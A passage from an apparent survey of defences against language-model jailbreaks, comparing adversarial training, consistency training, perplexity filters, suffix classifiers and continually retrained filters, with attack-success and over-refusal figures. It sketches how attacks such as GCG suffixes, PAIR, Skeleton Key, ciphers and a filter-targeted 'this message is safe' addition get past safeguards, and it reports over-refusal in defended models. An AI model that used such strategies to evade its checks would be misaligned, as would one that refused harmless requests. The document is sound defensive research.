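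| Llama 2 7B | none added | 86.7% | 24.2% | 30.8% | 41.0% | 18.2% | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 67.5% | 13.4% | 8.0% | 23.6% | 17.2% | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | ER-CAT | 65.8% | 4.6% | 2.0% | 15.6% | 10.4% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none added | 86.0% | 41.8% | 37.6% | 11.2% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CAT | 45.7% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ER-CAT | 29.7% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
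| Qwen 2.5 7B | none added | 91.1% | 46.2% | 58.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% | 59.8% | 15.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CAT | 77.1% | 15.2% | 0.2% | 20.6% | 21.2% | 17.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | ER-CAT | 74.1% | 13.6% | 1.4% | 16.8% | 15.4% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2B | none added | 64.0% | 21.0% | 15.4% | 41.8% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 41.8% | 4.4% | 0.2% | 18.0% | 11.2% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2B | ER-CAT | 40.4% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 10.4% | 6.2% | 1.6% |

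CAT cut Mistral's win rate from 90% to below 20%, while Qwen's fell by only 14 points. The models that kept more of their helpfulness tended to be easier to attack. Averaged over the six attacks, the attack success rate after CAT was about 12% for Qwen and Llama 2, which had the smallest falls in win rate, compared with 5% for Mistral and 2% for Llama 3.1, which had the largest. The same training settings seem to push some models much further towards refusal than others.

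The robustness gained from CAT also varies by model and attack. CAT lowered Qwen's ASR under GCG by 51 points, while its win rate fell by 14 points. Llama 3.1 was already hard to attack with suffixes, and CAT lowered its ASR under GCG by only 8 points, while its win rate fell by 40 points. Its ASR fell much further under DeepInception and PAIR, by about 37 points each.

Mistral's collapse is surprising given the earlier results, in which CAT lowered its MMLU score by 3.6 points and the model still answered every command in the Harmless set. The studies aren't directly comparable, because Fu and Wang used a later version of Mistral and trained different parts of the network. But a model can also answer every harmless command badly, which only a test that grades the replies would detect. A win rate reflects the quality of the replies but doesn't separate refusals from bad answers.

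ER-CAT adds a penalty that evens out the singular values of the embedding matrix. Fu and Wang conclude from four of the six models that it gives a better trade-off between helpfulness and robustness. Vicuna and Mistral became much more helpful than under CAT but somewhat easier to attack, with PAIR's ASR on Vicuna rising from 7.8% to 16.0%. Llama 2 and Qwen lost 2 to 3 points of win rate but resisted most attacks better. The case is strongest for Llama 2, where the average ASR fell from 12.4% to 5.7%.

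The other two models don't fit the claim. Llama 3.1's win rate fell by a further 16 points under ER-CAT, to 29.7%, and its average ASR rose from 2.1% to 2.5%. On Gemma, the two methods had almost the same win rate and average ASR.

Even where ER-CAT did better, the penalty may not be the reason, because ER-CAT also gave the adversarial loss less weight than CAT did. When Fu and Wang varied the strength of the penalty on Vicuna, the least helpful version, with a win rate of 57.2%, also had the lowest GCG attack success rate, at 12.0%. The most helpful version, with a win rate of 70.3%, had the highest attack success rate, at 30.0%.

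### Changing the size of the perturbation

A developer who finds the drop in helpfulness too great could train on weaker attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma 2B with CAPO, varying the maximum size ε of the embedding shift and the constant β. A smaller β requires a larger shift in the balance between the harmful reply and the refusal. They compared each model's MMLU score with the loss GCG reached when attacking it. A high loss means the attack made little progress.

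As *β* rose towards 0.5, GCG's loss fell from 6.1 to 0.8 and MMLU accuracy rose from about 25%, which is chance level, to 38%. The seven models ranged from very robust ones with no measurable ability to ones that were slightly more capable than usual but easier to attack than the original Gemma.

The paper contradicts itself about the effect of ε. The main text says that larger shifts (higher ε) give more robustness and less utility. But according to an appendix, as ε grew from 0.0125 to 0.1, GCG's loss fell from 14.9 to almost zero and MMLU rose from zero to 39%. That would mean that training on stronger attacks made the model less robust, so the appendix probably has the direction reversed. Either way, robustness and MMLU moved in opposite directions, and changing ε or β only trades one for the other.

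Training with weaker attacks also can't recover all the lost helpfulness, because fine-tuning does some damage even without attacks. Phi-3-Mini lost 4.1 points on MMLU when trained with CAPO's loss and no attacks, compared with 2.2 points when the attacks were included.

### Scaling the adapter

Many of these methods use LoRA, so the trained change to the original weights *W*₀ is a separate adapter, the product of two thin matrices *A* and *B*. The developer can then strengthen or weaken the whole defence after training:

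> *W* = *W*₀ + *λAB*

Setting *λ* to 0 restores the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the trained one. The MixAT researchers tried values from 0 to 1.5, in steps of 0.25, on Zephyr models trained with CAT and MixAT. The attack success rate fell as *λ* rose. Between 0 and 1, the models lost little usefulness and improved slightly on some tasks, but above 1, over-refusal began to make them much less useful. For MixAT, the researchers found that values between 0.5 and 1 gave good robustness with minimal loss of usefulness.

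At every setting, MixAT was about as useful as CAT or more useful, and its ASR fell faster as *λ* rose. MixAT has this advantage because of how it trains the adapter. Scaling the adapter strengthens or weakens its whole change to the weights. It can't teach the model to distinguish dangerous requests from ones that merely sound dangerous, so it too moves the model along an existing trade-off. But scaling requires no retraining, so a developer can try a dozen settings in the time it takes to test them.

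### LATPC's correction at inference

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, compared the hidden states of Llama 3 8B before and after adversarial training. Before training, the states for suspicious but harmless requests lay close to those for other harmless requests. Training made harmful requests easier to recognise, but it also moved the states for the suspicious requests to a region between those for harmless and harmful ones.

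Their method, LATPC, first trains the model to refuse while the refusal feature is suppressed, much as ReFAT does. It removes only the 30% of the feature's components that differ most consistently between harmful and harmless prompts. It then tries to undo the over-refusal each time the model reads a prompt. At each layer, a simple classifier estimates the probability that the hidden state *H* belongs to a suspicious but harmless request. If this exceeds a small threshold *P*₀, LATPC moves the state the shortest distance that brings the probability down to *P*₀:

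> new *H* = *H* + *δ* × *W*/|*W*|, where *δ* = [log(*P*₀/(1 − *P*₀)) − (*W*·*H* + *b*)] / |*W*|

Here *W* and *b* are the classifier's weights and offset. Suppose *W*·*H* + *b* is 3 (a probability of 95%), *P*₀ is 1% and *W* has length 2. Then *δ* is (−4.6 − 3)/2 = −3.8, so LATPC moves the state 3.8 units towards the region for plainly harmless requests.

Yi and colleagues measured over-refusal on 130 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful. The attack in this table combines a random search for tokens with a prompt template.

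| Model | Over-refusal: original | Trained, no correction | Trained, with correction | ASR: original | Trained, no correction | Trained, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0% | 52.3% | 36.2% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 13.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.5% | 83.1% | 45.0% | 94.3% | 10.7% | 26.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.1% | 48.5% | 33.1% | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On Mistral, the correction reduced over-refusal by 38 points but let through 16 points more attacks. Some developers would accept this trade of safety for compliance. Attacks likely increased in part because the classifier learned only to distinguish suspicious requests from plainly harmless ones. Its training doesn't prevent a harmful request from also triggering the correction and moving towards the harmless region.

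Gemma and Llama both improved. Gemma refused less and was no easier to attack. Llama also refused less, and its attack success rate fell from 67.9% to 13.8%. That drop is hard to explain, since the correction was designed to make the model refuse less. Perhaps the shift in hidden states happens to disrupt this particular attack.

The reported rates may understate how often LATPC over-refuses. Yi and colleagues took the classifier's suspicious examples from OR-Bench, which they also used for the test. They say these examples don't overlap with the adversarial training prompts, but don't say whether they overlap with the test prompts. They also give two over-refusal rates for the corrected Llama model, 36.2% here and 26.2% in their main comparison. Both are below the 44.6% for the targeted latent training of Sheshadri and colleagues, but only the lower one is below ReFAT's 29.2%. All these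 models scored between 62.2% and 63.1% on MMLU, compared with 62.6% for the original, so the MMLU scores again didn't reflect the extra refusals.

### On-policy consistency training

Most of the methods so far teach the model a fixed refusal. Consistency training instead trains the model to treat a disguised request as it already treats the same request in plain words, whether that means refusing or answering.

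Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two copies of a model and freeze one. The copy in training reads the disguised request and writes a reply. The frozen copy reads the plain request, and the training program checks how probable it finds each token of that reply. The quantity to reduce, averaged over the reply, is:

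> log *p*(token | disguised request, reply so far) − log *p*₀(token | plain request, reply so far)

If the copy in training begins a reply with "Sure" with probability 0.6 and the frozen copy does so with probability 0.01, the difference in natural log probability is about 4.1, and training makes that opening less likely. If the probabilities for "Sorry" are 0.3 and 0.9, the difference is about −1.1, and training makes that opening more likely. An older version of consistency training generates the frozen model's replies once, in advance, and trains on them as fixed examples. The new version is "on-policy", meaning that the model always learns from its own current replies.

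Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful HarmBench requests paired with PAIR's rewordings, and tested them on 100 others. Without training, the rewordings succeeded on 32% to 38% of requests. Both versions of consistency training, the older one and the on-policy one, reduced this to 4% or less. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model. Against the two Qwen 3 models, the attackers succeeded on 0% and 1% of requests when the defended models had on-policy training, and on 12% and 4% when they had the older version.

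The paper gives conflicting averages for the older version under this attack. The abstract reports a defence success rate of 87%, the introduction reports that the attack succeeded on 87% of requests, and the results section gives an average ASR of 5%. Only the 5% figure agrees with the figures for the individual models.

The two versions differed more in their side effects. On gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the older version reduced accuracy to single digits on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, while on-policy training preserved much of the model's ability. Han and colleagues also report that the older version caused significantly more over-refusal on this model, but in their main text they give no refusal rates for any of the models trained against jailbreaks.

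They did measure over-refusal in models they had trained with the same method for another purpose, which was to mention safety hazards unprompted. On a set of harmless questions, two of the three models scored at least as high as before this training, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1.

On-policy training gives a better trade-off than the older version, since the models resisted attacks about as well or better and lost less ability. Some of this advantage may come from the learning rate, which was ten times as high for the older version on all three models. High learning rates can damage a model's other abilities. Han and colleagues didn't compare their method with CAT, MixAT or any other form of adversarial training, and they didn't train on optimised suffixes. Their training pairs contained only harmful requests, so the models weren't trained to answer disguised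 harmless requests, although the method would allow it.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), which Han and colleagues build on, researchers took over-refusal into account when choosing a model. They picked the candidate with the highest harmonic mean of its scores on HarmBench and OR-Bench, a measure that is low if either score is low. For example, a model that blocks 99% of attacks but answers only 40% of harmless requests has an ordinary average of about 70% but a harmonic mean of 57%. The researchers then measured over-refusal on other prompts, from XSTest and WildJailbreak, so a model couldn't do well merely by suiting the test used to choose it.

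## Laboratory experiments with filters updated from observed attacks

The simplest filter against optimised suffixes needs no training and no attack artefacts. It runs the prompt through a language model and blocks it if the perplexity is too high. For a text of *n* tokens:

> perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × sum of log *p*(token | tokens before it) )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/30, the perplexity is 30. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a finding by Alon and Kamfonas that nearly 90% of GCG strings have a perplexity above 1,000.

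A long request can hide a suffix, because the formula averages over the whole prompt. Suppose a request has a perplexity of 30 and a 20-token suffix has one of 10,000. Together they score about 550 if the request is also 20 tokens long, but only about 54 if it is 180 tokens long. A windowed filter therefore scores the prompt in short pieces and blocks it if any piece is above the threshold.

Jain and colleagues tested both versions of the perplexity filter in their 2023 study, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in AdvBench, so that only the suffix could trigger the filter. Across five chat models, at most 1% of prompts with GCG suffixes got past the whole-prompt filter, and none got past the filter that checked ten-token windows.

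The whole-prompt filter also flagged 6.3% of harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% to 16%, depending on which chat model supplied the probabilities. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to lose about one harmless prompt in ten. They suggested sending suspicious prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

They also tried an adaptive attack, in which GCG had to lower the prompt's perplexity as well as elicit the harmful opening. Almost all the resulting prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and the suffixes had lost most of their effect. Cutting the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the ASR from 32% to 52%. GCG still struggled to meet both aims at once, though later attacks do this much better.

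### Fluent attacks and unusual harmless prompts

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, compared several detectors, each set to a 10% false-positive rate on XSTest. The table shows the share of prompts the perplexity filter caught. AutoDAN here refers to the genetic search method, which produces readable text.

| Prompts | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
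| GCG | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 32.8% | 0% | 67.2% |
| Prefilling | 39.2% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Harmful request alone | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |

The perplexity filter was the only detector in the comparison that caught every GCG prompt. The researchers' own detector, which reads the model's hidden states, caught between 85% and 97% of them. But the perplexity filter doesn't measure what a prompt asks for, so it let through nearly all the plain harmful requests. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, which used 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from public sources, a perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 test records.

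Harmless prompts can also have high perplexity, especially if they are long, full of typing errors or in several languages. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) compared 1,012 prompts with optimised suffixes from five kinds of attack, including GCG, with 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to match the perplexities of the more fluent attacks. The AUROC, here the probability that a random attack has a higher perplexity than a random harmless prompt, was between 0.46 and 0.51 on six models, no better than chance.

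That result follows from the choice of harmless prompts, so it is closer to how the filter would perform on a service with many multilingual users than to its accuracy on ordinary traffic. Windowed filters did better, but in a test on Llama 2 7B where half of all prompts were harmless, between 34% and 45% of the prompts they flagged were harmless.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues proposed a detector that looks for a lasting change within the prompt. At each token it measures the model's uncertainty about the next one, and compares this with the usual level for the service's own fixed instructions. It keeps a running total of the differences:

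> new total = max(0, old total + *Z*)

Here *Z* is the difference at the current token, in units of its normal variation. A rare word with a *Z* of 4 raises the total by 4, but four tokens at −1 bring it back to zero. A suffix of 20 tokens, each with a *Z* of 1, raises the total to 20, which may be enough to trigger the alarm.

On Llama 2 7B, about 20% of the prompts this detector flagged were harmless. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of attacks caught and the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.82, against 0.74 for the best windowed filter. On Vicuna 7B, both scored 0.77. The running total seems to matter more than the measure of uncertainty, because applying it to the ordinary token probabilities used in perplexity gave a higher F1 of 0.87 on Llama 2 7B.

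### A filter trained on 419,429 suffixes

A defender with a large collection of suffixes can train a classifier to recognise them. In *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) used 419,429 different suffixes from GCG and from AmpleGCG, an existing language model trained to write suffixes. They attached these to harmless Alpaca instructions and split each prompt into sentence-like segments. They then trained BERT, a small language model, to label each segment as ordinary text or part of a suffix.

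Their filter deletes the segments it flags and passes the rest to the chat model. Even if the filter works perfectly, the model still receives the plain harmful request, so the defence depends on a model that already refuses such requests. The researchers left Vicuna out of their tests because it answered 53.5% of the malicious requests without any suffix.

They attacked each request with up to 20 new suffixes and counted a success if any of them worked.

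| Model and source of suffixes | ASR without filter | ASR with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, AmpleGCG | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, newer AmpleGCG | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5, AmpleGCG | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4, newer AmpleGCG | 18.4% | 3.9% |

The abstract reports a reduction to below 4%, which doesn't match the result for GPT-3.5. The filter removed the suffix completely in only 76.4% of cases. In one failure, it left two ordinary words of the suffix, which were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5. The filter also reduced the ASR of attacks that other researchers had designed to evade perplexity filters, from about 80% to between 16% and 18% on GPT-3.5 in a sample of 50 requests.

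The suffixes were new, but they came from generators that had also supplied the training data. A classifier may learn patterns specific to one generator and miss suffixes from another, which this experiment doesn't test.

Khachaturov and Mullins describe the loss of performance on ordinary tasks as minimal. Accuracy changed by 1.5% or less on mathematics, science and truthfulness tests, but fell by 3.0% to 3.4% on HellaSwag and by 3.9% to 5.1% on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. Deleting text is a probable cause, since a question with a missing sentence can be impossible to answer. The user may not notice the deletion, because a shortened prompt can produce a fluent answer to the wrong question, whereas a blocked prompt produces an error message. The researchers acknowledge that unusual wording can trigger the classifier, but they don't report how many harmless prompts it altered.

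### Rapid Response, step by step

Collecting hundreds of thousands of examples takes time, and a new attack can do harm while the defender collects them. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a defender could update a filter after seeing a single example of a new attack. Their best method works as follows:

1. Observe one successful jailbreak. The researchers assume that someone can recognise a harmful reply afterwards, even if the system can't do so while it is writing the reply.
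2. Give the jailbreak to another language model, Llama 3.1 70B. Ask it to summarise the strategy and then write a prompt that uses the same strategy for a different harmful request. Repeat this 1,000 times, spread over many harmful requests.
3. Mix the jailbreaks and their variants with an equal number of harmless prompts. With six strategies, this gives roughly 6,000 of each. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
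4. Fine-tune the filter on the mixture, going through it once. The filter was Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter model that here read only the user's prompt.
5. Reset the threshold so that the system refuses as many harmless training prompts as it did before the update.

The last step keeps the filter from catching more attacks merely by blocking more of everything. Suppose an update raises the share of harmless prompts blocked from 2% to 3% at the same threshold. The defender raises the threshold until the filter blocks 2% of them again. If it still catches more attacks than it did before the update, it has become better at telling attacks from harmless prompts.

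The variants don't all have to work as jailbreaks, because the filter only needs to learn what such prompts look like. But some lost all their harmful content. One variant of a request for a bomb became a request for a household device to warn neighbours in an emergency. Training the filter on such a prompt, labelled as an attack, could teach it to block harmless requests.

Peng and colleagues tested six attack strategies. PAIR uses a language model to revise a prompt, and Crescendo uses one to steer a conversation. ReNeLLM hides the request inside another task, such as completing a computer program. Skeleton Key asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing. Of the other two, one fills the prompt with examples of compliance and the other puts the request in a cipher. They also tested the filter on a variant of each strategy that was left out of its training. For example, they trained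 it on Caesar ciphers and ASCII codes, then tested it on Morse code.

### Five ways to update

The researchers compared five ways of using the same examples to defend GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The table shows the results after one observed example of each attack strategy, averaged over the three models.

| Method | What the defender updates | Same kind of attack | Unseen variants |
|---|---|---|---|
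| Fine-tuning the filter | The filter's weights | ASR cut more than 240-fold | ASR cut more than 15-fold |
| Regular expressions | A list of text patterns to block, written by a language model | ASR cut more than 15-fold | Much weaker than on familiar attacks |
| Embedding classifier | A simple classifier that reads a numerical summary of the prompt | ASR reduced | Much weaker than on familiar attacks |
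| Examples in the filter's prompt | The five most similar known attacks, shown to the filter each time | ASR reduced | Held up better than the previous two |
| Defence prompt | A reminder about safety, added to the user's message | ASR reduced | Sometimes better than on familiar attacks |

A regular expression matches specific sequences of characters, so it can be very effective against a jailbreak that reuses the same wording. It is unlikely to catch Morse code if the defender wrote it for a different cipher. Fine-tuning can make the filter respond to broader features of an attack, which would explain why it does better on unseen variants. After a 15-fold cut, about one in fifteen of the attacks that worked before still get through.

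Fine-tuning worked much better with more variants. When the training set only repeated the one observed jailbreak of each kind, the average ASR over familiar and unseen attacks was 12%. With 1,000 attempted variants per strategy, it fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest, which had 405 billion parameters, lowered the ASR by about 40%, and the improvement was uneven across the models in between.

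The unseen variants test generalisation, but they aren't adaptive attacks, because Peng and colleagues chose them in advance and no attacker searched the updated filter for weaknesses. They note that attackers who know how the updates work may be able to exploit the process. One of their own attacks shows that the filter can be a target. The prompt with many examples of compliance at first failed against Llama Guard, so they added text aimed at the filter that described the messages as safe, and the prompt then got through.

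### What the updates cost on WildChat

All five methods raised the refusal rate on harmless WildChat prompts. Peng and colleagues plot the rates without giving the numbers, and call the increases acceptable. Fine-tuning the filter caused the smallest increase, which they call minimal in one place and modest in another. Fine-tuning can raise refusals even though the researchers reset the threshold, because they set it using the training prompts and measured refusals on other prompts.

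The experiments also give a reason to expect the updated filter to block more harmless prompts from other sources. Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on WildChat, and the update gave it thousands of harmless prompts from it, so part of the good result may come from fitting the filter to WildChat. A company whose users write about chemistry or computer security couldn't count on the same rate of blocked harmless prompts without adding examples from its own service to the update.

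WildChat is also an easy test because two automatic tools had already removed inappropriate content from the version used here. They probably also removed many of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that a safety filter is most likely to block. A test such as XSTest, on which adversarially trained models did badly, would have been a better measure of this kind of false positive.

### The missing suffixes

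None of the six strategies uses GCG or any other optimised suffix, so the 240-fold reduction can't be applied to suffix attacks. It is evidence that a filter can learn a family of attacks from one example when another language model can describe and imitate the strategy.

A gibberish suffix has no strategy to summarise. A language model asked for something similar might produce more gibberish, which could still be useful because the filter only has to recognise the style. But the filter might instead learn to recognise that model's gibberish and miss real suffixes. Running GCG or AmpleGCG would be a safer way to get variants, though it would take more computation. Khachaturov and Mullins showed that a small classifier can learn from hundreds of thousands of real suffixes, but they didn't test how many it needs. Neither study updated a filter on one suffix and then attacked it with others,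 which would settle the matter.

### AdaptiveGuard's search for unfamiliar prompts

Rapid Response starts after someone has noticed a jailbreak. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this detection. They had found that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard caught 72% of plain unsafe requests but only 12% of the same requests encoded in Base64. A filter that could detect prompts unlike anything in its training data could treat them as possible new attacks and learn from them.

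Their filter is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. They trained it on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts, all under 100 characters long, and used a separate set of jailbreaks to teach it the difference between ordinary and unusual prompts. The filter converts each prompt *x* into a list of numbers *f*(*x*) and measures its distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt:

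> distance = √[ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*) ]

This is the Mahalanobis distance, where *μ* is one of the two averages and Σ describes how much the training prompts vary in each direction. A shift of 5 counts as half a unit in a direction where prompts typically vary by 10, but five units where they vary by 1. The filter treats a prompt as unfamiliar if the smaller of its two distances exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts.

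In a test with 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds and 954 ordinary prompts, this method found 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. Those figures imply that it also flagged about 33 ordinary prompts, or 3.5% of them. The ten kinds included role-play, ciphers and translation into Zulu, but no GCG suffixes. Gibberish suffixes would probably look unfamiliar too, though fluent ones might not.

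Each unfamiliar prompt triggers one small LoRA update to the filter. Yang and colleagues fed the filter jailbreaks of one kind at a time and measured how many it caught from a separate set of 50. The filter reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard under the same procedure. Attacks using Zulu and Base64 took longer, and the slowest attack needed 38 updates. An update took 0.6 seconds and checking a prompt took 0.01 seconds, so the method is practical on modest hardware.

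Updating the filter was easier in the experiment than it would be on a live service, because the researchers had first removed the detector's mistakes, leaving only real jailbreaks in the updates. On a live service, an unfamiliar prompt might come from a customer writing in Zulu, and the system would need some way to label it before learning from it. The tests also didn't include harmless prompts in Zulu, Base64 or cipher, so a filter that blocked all Zulu would have scored perfectly on the Zulu attack.

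### How much AdaptiveGuard forgets

Training on new attacks can make a filter worse at its original task. To check for this, Yang and colleagues tested the updated AdaptiveGuard on 640 unsafe and 314 safe ordinary prompts. Its F1 score stayed at about 85% and varied by no more than 0.4% during the updates, while Llama Guard ended at 80%. They conclude that AdaptiveGuard loses very little of its original performance.

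The F1 score is hard to interpret because two-thirds of the test prompts were unsafe. A filter that flagged every prompt would catch all 640 unsafe ones, and 67% of its flags would be correct, giving an F1 of about 80%. The researchers got almost exactly that score when they updated all of the filter's weights instead of using LoRA, so that version may have blocked nearly every prompt.

Assuming that the score treats unsafe prompts as the class to detect, very different filters could reach even 85%. A filter with no false positives would score 85% if it missed about 165 of the unsafe prompts, and so would one that caught every unsafe prompt but blocked about 222 of the 314 safe ones, or 71%. The paper doesn't report a false-positive rate, so it is unclear which of these the tested filter more closely resembles. The stable score suggests that the updates changed little, but it doesn't show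 that the filter was usable to begin with.

The researchers also updated a single filter on all ten attacks in turn. It caught every test prompt from each attack, which they take as evidence that it can still detect earlier ones. But they describe testing the filter on each attack after updating it on that attack, so the result doesn't show whether it still caught the first attack after the update on the tenth.

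### STShield's one-token verdict

A defender can also train a detector without waiting for real attacks, by using the embedding attacks from CAT. *STShield* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds the detector into the chat model. The model writes its reply and then adds one token, "safe" or "harm". If the token is "harm", the system replaces the reply with a refusal.

In training, an attack shifts the embeddings of a harmful request over eight steps to produce a harmful reply followed by the token "safe", so it targets the model and the detector together. A separate check then decides whether the reply was actually harmful, and training makes the correct token more likely. The researchers used 100 harmful requests for this, and 1,000 ordinary ones on which the model learned to reply as before and add "safe".

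They tested the result on 50 harmful requests. In the first two columns of figures, any reply without a refusal phrase counts as a success, while in the last column GPT-4 is the judge. AdvPrompter is another language model trained to write suffixes, and LLM-Fuzzer generates and revises whole jailbreak prompts.

| Attack | Vicuna 13B, refusal phrases | Llama 2 7B, refusal phrases | Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 as judge |
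|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG | 100% → 30% | 100% → 12% | 50% → 0% |
| AdvPrompter | 100% → 34% | 98% → 0% | 20% → 0% |
| PAIR | 36% → 18% | 18% → 2% | 6% → 0% |
| TAP | 28% → 22% | 18% → 2% | 12% → 2% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 78% → 28% | 6% → 10% | 22% → 6% |

The detector stopped most of the suffix attacks, although its training data contained no suffixes. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two ways of counting successful attacks give very different results for the undefended model. The researchers also tested a version of Llama 2 trained with CAT. AmpleGCG's attack success rate against it was 100% when measured by refusal phrases and 44% when judged by GPT-4, hardly better than with no defence. This conflicts with the large gains that Xhonneux and colleagues measured for CAT against GCG, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

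STShield adds only about 0.02 seconds to an ordinary reply, because the model has already processed the whole conversation by the time it writes the last token. But the system has to hold the reply back until then, so users can't read it as the model writes.

Building the detector into the model also brings back a problem that a separate filter avoids, because the training makes ordinary answers slightly worse. The average MT-Bench score fell from 6.54 to 6.24 for Vicuna and from 6.26 to 6.08 for Llama 2. Refusals on AlpacaEval didn't increase, and the share of prompts answered went from 89.7% to 91.4%, but this depended on the ordinary requests in the training data. When Wang and colleagues left out the loss computed on those requests, the system stopped every jailbreak in two test sets but answered none of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts.

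## Filters retrained on user traffic over time

In the laboratory tests of updated filters, researchers chose the attacks and when each one appeared, but users and attackers on a live service keep changing what they send. The prompts therefore drift away from those the filter trained on, which is called distribution shift. A test hides this shift if the developer splits the data at random. With a year of prompts, the filter would train on some of December's jailbreaks before being tested on June's, and the test would overstate how well it will do next year. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) therefore treats a split by date as compulsory, and notes that data from a single moment can't show drift however it is split.

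The operator of a live filter may not notice its accuracy falling. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a drop from 95% to 80% produces no error message, because nobody labels the prompts as they arrive. Leong tested an alarm that compares a filter's recent scores with earlier ones. It detected the change in 86.8% of simulated streams, but the change was from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which is much more obvious than gradual drift. On mixed traffic, false alarms rose more than fivefold unless the alarm was recalibrated.

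### Ten months of jailbreaks

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023 to measure how jailbreaks change over time. They describe the data as real user interactions, which is true of the harmless prompts but not of most of the jailbreaks.

The harmless prompts come from WildChat, which Rapid Response also used. About 900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a collection of posts from Discord, Reddit and two other sites, which the researchers relabelled by hand. They simulated the other 3,000 from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people shared and voted on jailbreak templates.

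The simulation draws ten jailbreaks a day from 76 templates. On average, half the draws imitate novices, who pick a template in proportion to its total votes. The rest imitate experienced users, who pick in proportion to how fast it is gaining votes. If one template has 300 votes and gained 5 today, and another has 100 and gained 20, novices choose the first three times as often as the second, while experienced users choose the second four times as often as the first. The researchers then attached a different harmful question to nearly every jailbreak.

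Each template therefore appears about 40 times on average, which gives a detector many examples to learn from. Real attackers who rewrote their prompts after every failure would be harder to detect.

### Retraining without new human labels

Piet and colleagues built a detector from Llama 3.2 3B that reads only the prompt. They updated it as follows:

1. Train the detector on the first month of prompts, using human labels.
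2. Let it label all the prompts that arrive in the following week.
3. Add these prompts to the training set, treat the detector's labels as correct, and retrain.
4. Use the new detector to label the next week's prompts, and repeat.

The paper compares this with a detector that was never retrained and one retrained every week on correct labels. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each detector missed at a given false-positive rate.

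| Training | Missed at 1% false positives | Missed at 0.1% false positives | Last month only, at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month only | 2.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 0.2% | 0.3% | not given |

The fixed detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first, and its miss rate rose more than twentyfold in nine months. If the jailbreaks were spread evenly over that period, it missed roughly 150 of 3,500, while the self-trained detector missed about 10. Human labels brought no further improvement.

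A detector can learn to catch new jailbreaks by retraining on its own labels, because new jailbreaks often reuse parts of old ones. For example, a prompt might combine a familiar role-play opening with a new closing phrase. If the detector labels the prompt as a jailbreak because of the opening, retraining links the closing phrase to jailbreaks too. The detector may then catch a later prompt that has the phrase but not the opening.

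### How self-labelling can go wrong

The same process can entrench mistakes. If the detector labels a new jailbreak as harmless, retraining teaches it to let similar prompts through. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analysed this risk for simple linear classifiers. Leaving out terms for limited data and unavoidable error, they prove that one update satisfies:

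> new loss ≤ 2/(1 − *ρR*) × old loss

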